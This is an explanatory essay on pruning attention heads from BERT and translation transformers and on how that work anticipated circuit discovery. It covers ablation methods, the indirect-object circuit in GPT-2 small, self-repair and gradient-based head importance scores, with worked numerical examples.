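# Attention-head pruning in BERT and what it anticipated of automated circuit discovery

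## BERT, attention heads and what a circuit is

Attention-head pruning removes whole attention heads from a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Each layer of the network has several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between the words of a text. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers pruned heads from translation models and from BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and found that they could often remove a large share of the heads with little loss of accuracy. Some researchers wanted smaller and faster models, while others wanted to know what the heads did. From 2023 on, researchers used closely related mathematics for automated circuit discovery, which searches for the small set of connected components that a model uses to carry out a particular task.

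### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every token's vector in two steps. In the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the first step is attention, and only there does information pass from one token position to another. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the second should contribute to the first. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

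Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key vector. Without the division by √dₖ, vectors with many entries would give very large scores, and the softmax would have gradients too small to train on. When a head gives a token a large weight, researchers say the head attends to that token.

Vaswani and colleagues joined the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplied the result by one output matrix. If one cuts that matrix into a block per head, the same calculation becomes a sum, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, spelled out:

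MHAtt(x) = Σₕ Attₕ(x)

Here Attₕ(x) is the output of head h after multiplication by its own block. Head pruning depends on each head contributing a separate term, which an experimenter can delete without changing the rest of that layer's sum. Heads in later layers then receive a different input, so their outputs may change.

The second step of the layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, which processes each position separately. Both steps have a residual connection, meaning that the layer adds each step's output to that step's input. A token's vector is therefore a running total of what earlier components have contributed. Elhage and colleagues call this total the residual stream, and a component can use what another added many layers before. In the original transformer, which BERT follows closely, a normalisation step rescales the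 total after each addition, so calling it a plain sum is a slight simplification.

### BERT and its benchmarks

BERT is a stack of such layers in which every token can attend to every other, to its left or right. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of the model. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in all), vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. In pre-training, the first of two training stages, the model learns from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them behind a placeholder, and has the model predict the originals from the words around them. The model also learns to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text.

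Fine-tuning then turns the pre-trained model into a classifier. Devlin and colleagues put a special marker at the front of every input and fed the marker's final vector to a new layer that gives a probability for each label. They trained all the parameters, old and new, for a few passes over labelled examples. Each task therefore has its own copy of BERT with its own weights, and a result about the heads of one copy may not hold for another.

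The relevant tasks come from *GLUE*, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. The last column gives the test scores, out of 100, that Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT-base.

| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | Measure | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 | accuracy | 84.6 |
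| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | accuracy | 90.5 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | accuracy | 93.5 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical English | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 52.1 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | F1 | 88.9 |

Matthews correlation is a score for tasks with classes of unequal size, and uninformed guessing gets a 0. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the model flags. The MNLI figure is for test texts from the same genres as the training data, while a second "mismatched" set covers other genres.

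Translation needs a different metric. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002), counts how many of a translation's words and runs of up to four words also occur in human reference translations, and lowers the score of translations that are too short. Its original scale runs from 0 to 1, but later papers usually multiply by 100. Translation transformers also have more kinds of attention than BERT. An encoder processes the source sentence, and a decoder produces the translation. Each has heads that attend within it, and the decoder also has heads that attend to the encoder's output.

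### From masks to graphs

To switch heads off one by one, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a mask variable ξₕ in front of each term of the sum:

MHAtt(x) = Σₕ ξₕ Attₕ(x)

When every mask ξₕ is 1, this is the ordinary model. Setting one of them to 0 removes that head's output. Michel and colleagues set each mask to either 0 or 1 in their experiments, but the formula also allows values in between, so we can differentiate the loss with respect to each mask. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Its gradient with respect to a mask is the rate at which the loss changes as the mask moves slightly from its current value. One forward and one backward pass give this rate for every mask at once, whereas removing the heads one at a time requires a separate evaluation for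 each.

Accuracy and loss compare a pruned model's outputs with the correct labels. Work on circuits more often compares them with the intact model's outputs, including its mistakes, commonly using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), where P and Q are the probabilities that the intact and pruned models assign to each possible output y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and gets larger the more they differ.

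The reduced model can be described more finely than as a list of heads. Because of the residual connection, the input to any component is the token embedding plus the outputs of the components before it. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph in which each head or MLP is a node and each term in a component's input is an edge, the path by which one node's output enters another. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) splits each head further, into separate inputs for its query, key and value, which gives about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a model with as many heads as BERT-base. Removing an edge leaves the node's other connections in place, whereas removing a node cuts all of them. For this reason, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts its masks on edges.

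A circuit is a subgraph of a network, made up of some of its nodes and some of the edges between them. The term came from work on image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In* (2020), the nodes of a circuit are features, the patterns neurons respond to, and the edges are the weights between them. For language models, most researchers have settled for coarser nodes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the now usual test, in which a circuit explains a task faithfully if the model keeps its behaviour on a dataset for that task when everything outside the circuit is ablated, or disabled. The researcher chooses both the dataset and the method of ablation.

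### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Unlike BERT, GPT-2 predicts the next token and lets each token attend only to itself and earlier ones. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Here that is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its average logit difference, the right name's raw score minus the wrong one's, was 3.56.

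One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out a very similar procedure. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and add a signal about its position. Induction Heads add much the same signal indirectly. Previous Token Heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the word after it, and the Induction Heads attend to that word. At the last token of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and add the signal to the queries of the Name Mover Heads. The three Name Movers attend to names and copy whichever name they attend to into the output. The altered queries make them attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

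Two classes of heads fit the procedure less neatly. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this may hedge against confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads do not normally move the answer to the output, but start to do so when the regular Name Mover Heads are removed.

The evidence for this account came mostly from interventions. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's signal along one direct route with the signal it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that route mattered. They first tested routes to the output and found the Name Movers. They then tested routes to the Name Movers' queries and found four S-Inhibition Heads. A third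 round identified the heads that detect the repetition.

Wang and colleagues then tested each class of head separately. To check that Name Movers copy, they passed name vectors directly through a head's value and output matrices and looked at which tokens this favoured. The original name was among the top five over 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. To find out what the repetition detectors pass on, they altered the position of the repeated name and its identity separately. Feeding in outputs with a false position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. A false identity at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly send a pointer to a place in the sentence, which ranking heads by importance could not have revealed.

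Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. When they replaced everything outside it with average activations, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They judged this insufficient by itself, and their comparison with a simpler circuit supports this. The simpler circuit, which had no backup or negative heads, missed the full model's logit difference by only 0.1, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. But the simpler circuit did worse on completeness, their term for whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after losing the same heads. The 26-head circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but failed it for sets that a greedy search had picked to expose differences, with gaps of up to 3.09.

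A surprising result led to the completeness test. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads made up for the loss. Someone pruning heads based only on the damage their removal does would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter.

The account leaves out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled. It also does not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do. More recently, Rai and colleagues varied the wording and complexity of the indirect-object sentences, for example by adding a third person, and looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small on each variant. In six of seven pairs of variants, only one of the two circuits also worked on the other variant's sentences, and in the seventh pair neither did. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*,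 He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random training seed. All six solved the task with 98.9 to 99.8% accuracy. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when replaced with those from another sentence, reliably swapped the answer too. This set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. A circuit therefore describes one set of weights on one set of sentences, and models with similarly high accuracy can have different circuits.

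Even so, the indirect-object circuit shows what a mechanistic claim looks like. Such a claim specifies which components are involved, what each one computes, and how the output of one becomes the input of the next, with interventions as evidence for each part. Researchers who pruned BERT's heads also used interventions, years earlier and on models of similar size. How close did head pruning come to that standard?

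## Removing one head at a time

The simplest way to find out whether a model needs a head is to switch the head off and test the model again. Michel and colleagues did this with two trained models. One was a large English-to-French translation transformer with three kinds of attention, six layers of each kind, and 16 heads per layer. The other was BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another. In each trial they set one head's mask to 0, which replaced its output with zeros, and measured BLEU or accuracy again. They did not retrain the model, so the remaining heads could not adjust to compensate, and whatever performance remained came from abilities the model already had.

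### One head gone, or one head left

Removing a single head from the translation model's encoder rarely made a difference. The full model scored 36.05 BLEU. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed this score significantly (p < 0.01), and half of those improved it. Across all the removals, the largest drop was 0.53 points and the largest gain was 0.24. If no removal had any effect, about one of the 96 would still pass this threshold by chance, so most of the eight effects are probably real, but they are small. In BERT, too, most removals left accuracy close to its original value, and some raised it.

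Michel and colleagues then removed all but one head in a layer, keeping each head in turn, and reported the best result. In BERT, no layer lost more than 0.96 percentage points of accuracy this way, and three gained slightly. None of the twelve changes was statistically significant, though a loss of 0.96 points would still mean about one extra error in every hundred sentence pairs. Results varied more between layers in the translation model. Keeping only one head in a layer of the decoder's attention to its own translation lowered the score by at most 0.04 BLEU. Doing the same in the last layer of attention from the translation to the source lowered it by 13.56, more than a third of the model's score.

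Using the same text to choose which head to keep and to compute the final score inflates that score. Michel and colleagues therefore repeated the test and chose the head on separate data. The results for BERT barely changed. In the translation model, reducing a layer to one head now changed the score significantly for half of the 18 layers, and doing so in the last encoder-decoder layer lowered BLEU by 18.89 points.

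In each BERT trial, only one layer was reduced to a single head. The other eleven layers kept all twelve, so 133 of the 144 heads were still working. The result therefore does not show that BERT could run with one head in every layer, and accuracy fell sharply once Michel and colleagues removed enough heads from all layers together.

They also checked whether the same heads matter on different data. For BERT, they compared the effect of removing each head on the "matched" MNLI texts with its effect on the "mismatched" texts, which come from genres outside the training data. The correlation was above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects on one set tended to have the largest effects on the other. They found similar results for the translation model on a second set of texts. The agreement is moderate, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance, but most of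 the effects are so small that noise alone would keep the correlation well below 1.

### When either of two heads is enough

Michel and colleagues concluded that "most heads are redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification "given the rest of the model" is important because a head can do useful work on every input and still be redundant in this sense if another head does the same work.

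A small example makes this concrete. Suppose that two heads, x and y, both look for the word "not" and each output 1 when they find it. An MLP then computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. This is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. On a sentence that contains "not", removing heads has these effects:

| Heads still on | Calculation | Output |
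|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 − ReLU(−1) | 1 |
| x only | 1 − ReLU(0) | 1 |
| y only | 1 − ReLU(0) | 1 |
| neither | 1 − ReLU(1) | 0 |

A model might perform just as well with either head x or head y removed, but fail completely with both removed. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would give each a score of zero, and would break the model by deleting both based on those scores.

We can put a number on what the single tests miss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a standard formula for the interaction between two components:

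I = δ(x and y) − δ(x) − δ(y)

Here δ is the change in output when the components in brackets are removed. In the example, I = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the whole effect is interaction. If the effects of two heads simply add up, I is 0. I can also be negative. If the MLP needed both heads (an AND gate), δ would be 1 whether one or both were removed, so I would be −1, and adding the two single-head results would count the same loss twice. BERT-base has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups can interact as well, so nobody can test every combination.

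Conmy and colleagues built this OR gate into a one-layer transformer with two heads and tried three automatic search methods on it, none of which found both inputs. Their own algorithm, ACDC, tries removing connections one at a time. It discarded the first input because the second was still there, and then had to keep the second. A method that learns masks also found only one. The head importance score, which uses gradients instead of removals, found neither because the gradient is zero when both heads are on. The number inside the formula's ReLU is then −1, so a slight change to either head leaves the output at exactly 1.

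The result is different if we start with both heads off and switch them on one at a time. Switching on either x or y changes the output from 0 to 1, so this test finds both inputs of an OR gate. It misses both inputs of an AND gate, because the output stays at 0 when only one head is on. Restoring single heads therefore shows which are sufficient while the rest are absent, whereas removing single heads shows which are necessary while the rest are present.

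### Heads that make up for missing ones

Trained models do contain this kind of redundancy. In the indirect-object circuit, disabling all the Name Mover Heads at once barely reduced GPT-2 small's performance, because backup heads took over. Gong and colleagues recently found that removing the three Name Movers and the eight backup heads together caused 1.9 times the total damage from removing each head alone.

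Backup heads change what they do when the Name Movers are gone, unlike the heads in the toy OR gate, each of which does the same thing whether or not the other is present. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop spare capacity.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They tested whole attention layers on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a given player plays. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when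 they replace the layer's output and let all the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input they may need.

The later layers offset the damage in two ways. One later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's score lowered it less when it was already reduced. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warned against concluding from a small ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

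Removing a single head is a smaller change than removing a whole layer, so the effect might not have held for single heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested this in several model families on text like the models' training data. They defined self-repair as the drop in the correct token's score expected from a head's direct effect, minus the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token scored higher without the head.

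Part of this self-repair comes from rescaling, not from spare heads. Before the model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, and regard the figure as a rough guide.

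Rushing and Nanda also suggest that self-repair may explain why Michel and colleagues could remove single heads with so little effect on performance. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because all the models in these experiments, unlike BERT, predict the next token. BERT rescales its residual stream after every addition, so the arithmetic effect could occur in each of its layers, but Rushing and Nanda did not test that.

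Self-repair matters less if the goal is only to find the most important heads. Rushing and Nanda expect most of these to stand out anyway, because self-repair is usually partial and a few heads matter far more than the rest. Backup heads are harder to find. Gong and colleagues proved that a dormant backup and a useless head can look identical on every measurement of single heads in the intact model, including activations, gradients and the effect of removal. They instead measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the Name Movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. They scored each ranking by the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking by single removals in the intact model scored 0.603, and the new ranking scored 0.941. The score fell to about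 0.40 when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the researcher must already know part of the circuit to choose the right heads to remove first.

### What goes in the head's place

To remove a head, an experimenter has to replace its output in the layer's sum with some other value. Michel and colleagues used zeros, which suits making a model smaller because zeroing a head has the same effect as deleting it. But zero is an arbitrary choice when the goal is to learn what the head contributes, as Wang and colleagues pointed out. A head may add much the same vector on every input, and later components may have come to depend on that vector.

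*Mean ablation* addresses this by replacing the head's output with its average over some dataset. This removes only the variation around the average, whereas zero ablation removes the average as well. Zero ablation is still common. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses it as the main method because the practical versions of mean ablation often showed little difference between groups of heads. A large performance drop in that study is therefore evidence only of how much the model depends on the heads when their output is removed completely.

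In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on a second input, stores the head's output, and substitutes it for the head's own output when running the model on the original input. This is called *counterfactual ablation* when the two inputs differ in only one respect. For the indirect-object task, the second input can be the same sentence with three unrelated names. The substitution then removes only the information about which name occurs twice, and leaves the head's signals about grammar, or about the need for a name, roughly unchanged. Some papers call counterfactual ablation "resample ablation", but others use that term only when the second input is chosen at random.

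Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that the model needed, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. An output from another sentence may mislead later layers about what the input says, and an unusual value such as zero may produce a combination of activations that the model never met in training. Li and Janson propose to reduce spoofing by replacing the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

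a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the intact model's output on input X, M(X, a) is its output when the constant a replaces the head's output, and L measures the gap between them. The constant with the smallest expected gap, a*, is found by gradient descent. No other input-independent replacement has a smaller expected gap. If the replacement is random, its expected gap is an average of the expected gaps for individual constants, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. Zeros and means are constants, so the result also covers them.

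The choice of ablation method made a large difference in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component (a head or an MLP), optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as replacement from a random input. So for a typical component, most of the damage from zeroing came from using zero as the replacement value. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

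| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | What a drop in performance indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The model relied on the head's output, possibly only on its constant part |
| Mean | The average output over a dataset | The model relied on something that varies across that dataset |
| Counterfactual | The output on a matched input | The model relied on information about whatever differs between the two inputs |
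| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | No constant can stand in for the head |

None of these is best for every purpose. Counterfactual ablation is the most specific, but it requires matched inputs, which are easy to construct for sentences with two names and hard to construct for a task as broad as MNLI. Optimal ablation doesn't need matched inputs, but the constant must be fitted for each task, and the method misses anything the head contributes identically on every example of that task.

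Patching does not remove the problem of interaction, either. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved that the result of patching one component includes interaction effects, which depend on the state of other components, although researchers usually read it as that component's own effect. The interaction effects grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. This is a reason to prefer replacements close to the original, and zeros are often far from it.

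Even natural replacements can take a model outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose that all normal activations lie within a circle of radius r, including (r, 0) and (0, r). Replacing the first coordinate of (0, r) with that of (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. Patching one head while the others keep their own outputs carries the same risk. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if the rest of the network ignores it, and pernicious if it sets off a computation that the model never uses on real inputs. A pernicious departure can lead an experiment to produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

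In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. The distance between an altered activation and its nearest normal neighbour did little to identify the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. On one task, those interventions were generally closer to normal than the others. In the unmodified GPT-2 small and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units working outside their normal range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of optimised intervention on one task. These figures may be too low, because the detector was unreliable for pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range. The experiments also altered the residual stream rather than removing heads. Still, the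 results suggest that the pernicious case, in which an intervention succeeds through a normally dormant pathway, is uncommon in models of about BERT's size.

### How much the choice changes the result

The same circuit can score very well or very badly depending on how it is tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit, which had kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original test. That test used mean ablation, removed whole nodes, and treated each head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. Miller and colleagues varied these choices. Removing edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version that best matches the original hypothesis. Replacing mean with counterfactual ablation lowered the scores, and so did ablating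 at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit assigned a higher logit to the wrong name than to the right one.

The result also depended on the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then calculated the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a much higher figure. The percentages for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands, so the average can be good even when the circuit does not behave like the model on many sentences. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier papers on locating behaviour inside language models, and no two had used the same method.

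Some of this variation arises because different ablations define different tasks. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that Conmy and colleagues had also studied. Its weights come from a program rather than training, so its workings are fully known. At each position in a string, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its heads receives information about token positions. Those positions are the same for every input, so patching in that information from another string changes nothing and makes the connection appear unnecessary, while zeroing it makes the connection appear essential. Both results are correct, and the researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. Similarly, a researcher studying the indirect-object circuit should use zero ablation to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and mean ablation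 to include only the choice between the two names.

The choice between zeros and averages does not always matter this much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on Llama-3.1-8B, using the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with averages, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Effects this large show up with either method, but most of the effects that Michel and colleagues measured were far smaller.

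Huang (2026) audited single-head zero ablation in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn on a simple copying task. The existing code that Huang started from zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads together, so it did not remove an individual head. Its results had a correlation of 0.057 with those of the corrected version, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. The formula that Michel and colleagues used avoids this error because it masks each head's own term in the sum.

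Huang also showed that accuracy can hide a head's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, and near such a ceiling, removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing any of its answers. The log-probability of the right answer does reflect this change. By that measure, the five most important heads had an average effect of 0.412 on examples not used to choose them, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five. But removing them also hurt the model on arithmetic, and in a larger rerun the difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). A large effect on one task is therefore weak evidence that a head is specialised for it.

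The objection to zeros is more serious for the heads that seemed important in the 2019 experiments than for those that seemed dispensable. If zeroing a head leaves a model's outputs almost unchanged, then a constant can replace that head, and the optimal constant would do at least as well. The model can therefore do without the head, given the others, whether or not zero is a natural value. This conclusion does require that the outputs really are unchanged, and Michel and colleagues measured only accuracy and BLEU. Where removing heads did hurt, the zeros may have caused some of the damage, including some of the 13.56 BLEU points that the translation model lost when a single head remained in its last encoder-decoder layer.

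## Gradient scores and removing heads in order of importance

Testing heads individually does not show how many can be removed together, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Michel and colleagues therefore scored each head, ranked the heads from all layers in a single list, and removed them starting with the lowest-scoring.

### From a mask to a score

The score uses the mask ξₕ that multiplies the output of head h:

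Iₕ = E |∂L(x)/∂ξₕ|

L(x) is the loss on input x, E is the average over inputs, and all masks are set to 1. A head gets a high score if a slight change in its mask would typically change the loss a lot.

A slight change in the mask changes the head's output in proportion to the output itself, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂ξₕ = Attₕ(x)ᵀ ∂L/∂Attₕ(x)

To score a head, we multiply each number in its output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that number and add up the products. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes these gradients for all heads in one forward and one backward pass. Michel and colleagues averaged the results over the training data or a subset of it.

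Removing a head moves its mask from 1 to 0. If the loss changed along a straight line between those two points, the slope at 1 would give the whole effect:

L(ξₕ = 0) − L(ξₕ = 1) ≈ (0 − 1) × ∂L/∂ξₕ = −∂L/∂ξₕ

The gradient score is a first-order Taylor estimate of how zero-ablating a head changes the loss. The estimate is good when the loss is nearly linear between the head's actual output and zero, and poor when the loss curves. Replacing zero with the head's output on a contrasting input turns the same calculation into attribution patching, which later became a standard tool for finding circuits.

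Michel and colleagues noted that their score is equivalent to one from Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), who used it in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* to remove feature maps, the grids of outputs that each filter in an image-recognition network produces. The idea dates to the late 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky gave each unit of a small network a coefficient, with 1 for a normal unit and 0 for an absent one, and used the derivative at 1 to estimate the effect of removing the unit. They never had to change the coefficients, which they described as a notational convenience. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) still includes a score of this type among its baselines, but it multiplies each weight by its own gradient and takes absolute values before combining the results for a head.

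### Why the gradients need an absolute value

Without the absolute value, the score would be close to zero for every head of a well-trained model. Turning down a head's mask has the same effect as shrinking that head's block of the output matrix, which training has already adjusted to reduce the average loss. At a minimum of that loss, small changes to the weights, such as shrinking the block slightly, have no first-order effect on it.

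Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, dealt with vanishing gradients by using second derivatives. They wanted to delete single weights from a network that reads handwritten digits, and wrote the change in its error E as a Taylor series:

δE = Σᵢ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ + higher-order terms

Here δuᵢ is the change in weight i, gᵢ is the first derivative of the error with respect to that weight, and the hᵢⱼ are the second derivatives. Le Cun and colleagues kept only the sum with hᵢᵢ. They dropped the first sum because the gradient is zero at a minimum, and the higher-order terms because they assumed that the error is nearly quadratic. They also dropped the sum over pairs of weights, which describes interactions, because their network of about 2,600 weights would have needed a matrix of 6.5 million entries. Deleting weight k means changing it by −uₖ,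 so the predicted increase in error, which they called the weight's saliency, is hₖₖuₖ²/2.

The predictions matched the real error until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 weights, or 30% of the total. After that, the error rose faster than predicted. They attributed this partly to the missing pair terms, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and partly to higher-order effects. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included all the second derivatives and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

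Molchanov and colleagues returned to first derivatives. The derivative averages to zero over a dataset but is usually not zero on a single example, so they took its absolute value for each example before averaging. If the derivatives follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their mean absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The score therefore reflects how much the derivative varies from one example to the next. Second derivatives took 30 times as long to compute in their implementation.

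### A worked example

Suppose that a model's prediction is the sum of what two heads contribute:

prediction = 0.6 m₁ + 0.4 m₂

Both masks are at 1, so the prediction is 1.0. The two training examples have targets 1.1 and 0.9, and the loss is the squared error. The prediction is off by 0.1 on each example, so the mean loss is 0.01, which is the lowest possible for any single prediction on these targets.

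The derivative of the loss with respect to m₁ is 2 × (prediction − target) × 0.6, which is −0.12 on the first example and +0.12 on the second. For m₂, 0.4 replaces 0.6, which gives −0.08 and +0.08.

To find the real effect of removing head 1, we set m₁ to 0. The prediction drops to 0.4, the squared errors become 0.49 and 0.25, and the mean loss rises from 0.01 to 0.37. Without head 2, the prediction is 0.6 and the mean loss is 0.17.

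| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average derivative | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute derivative (the head importance score) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Second-order estimate | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Real rise in mean loss after removal | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Neither head appears to matter when judged by the signed average. The head importance score ranks the heads correctly but underestimates their effects, giving a third of the true effect for head 1 and half for head 2. The second-order estimate is exact here because squared error is quadratic in each mask. It would also be an approximation for a real language model, whose loss is not quadratic in the masks.

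The score also depends on how accurate the model already is. If the targets were 1.01 and 0.99, the scores would fall to 0.012 and 0.008, while removing the heads would still raise the loss by 0.36 and 0.16. A head that contributes only on examples the model gets exactly right would score zero, even if removing it would greatly raise the loss. The cross-entropy loss normally used to train classifiers has a similar weakness, because its gradient shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the right answer.

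Mozer and Smolensky had run into this problem with a network that learned a rule and one exception. Its output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit handled the rule, which accounts for 15 of the 16 cases, and another handled the exception. With squared error, the exception's unit wrongly scored higher than the rule's, at 0.033 to 0.029. The network had learned the exception last, so its remaining error on that case was larger and dominated the average. Mozer and Smolensky switched to computing the scores with absolute error, and got 1.49 for the rule and 0.17 for the exception. In the two-head example, absolute error would give scores of 0.6 and 0.4, against real increases of 0.5 and 0.3.

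Molchanov and colleagues tested the gradient score on an image network fine-tuned to recognise bird species. They removed each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn and ranked the maps by the absolute change in loss. Within layers, the gradient ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking by change in loss. Across layers, the correlation was only 0.14, because the typical size of the scores varied with depth. It rose to 0.73 after they divided each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer.

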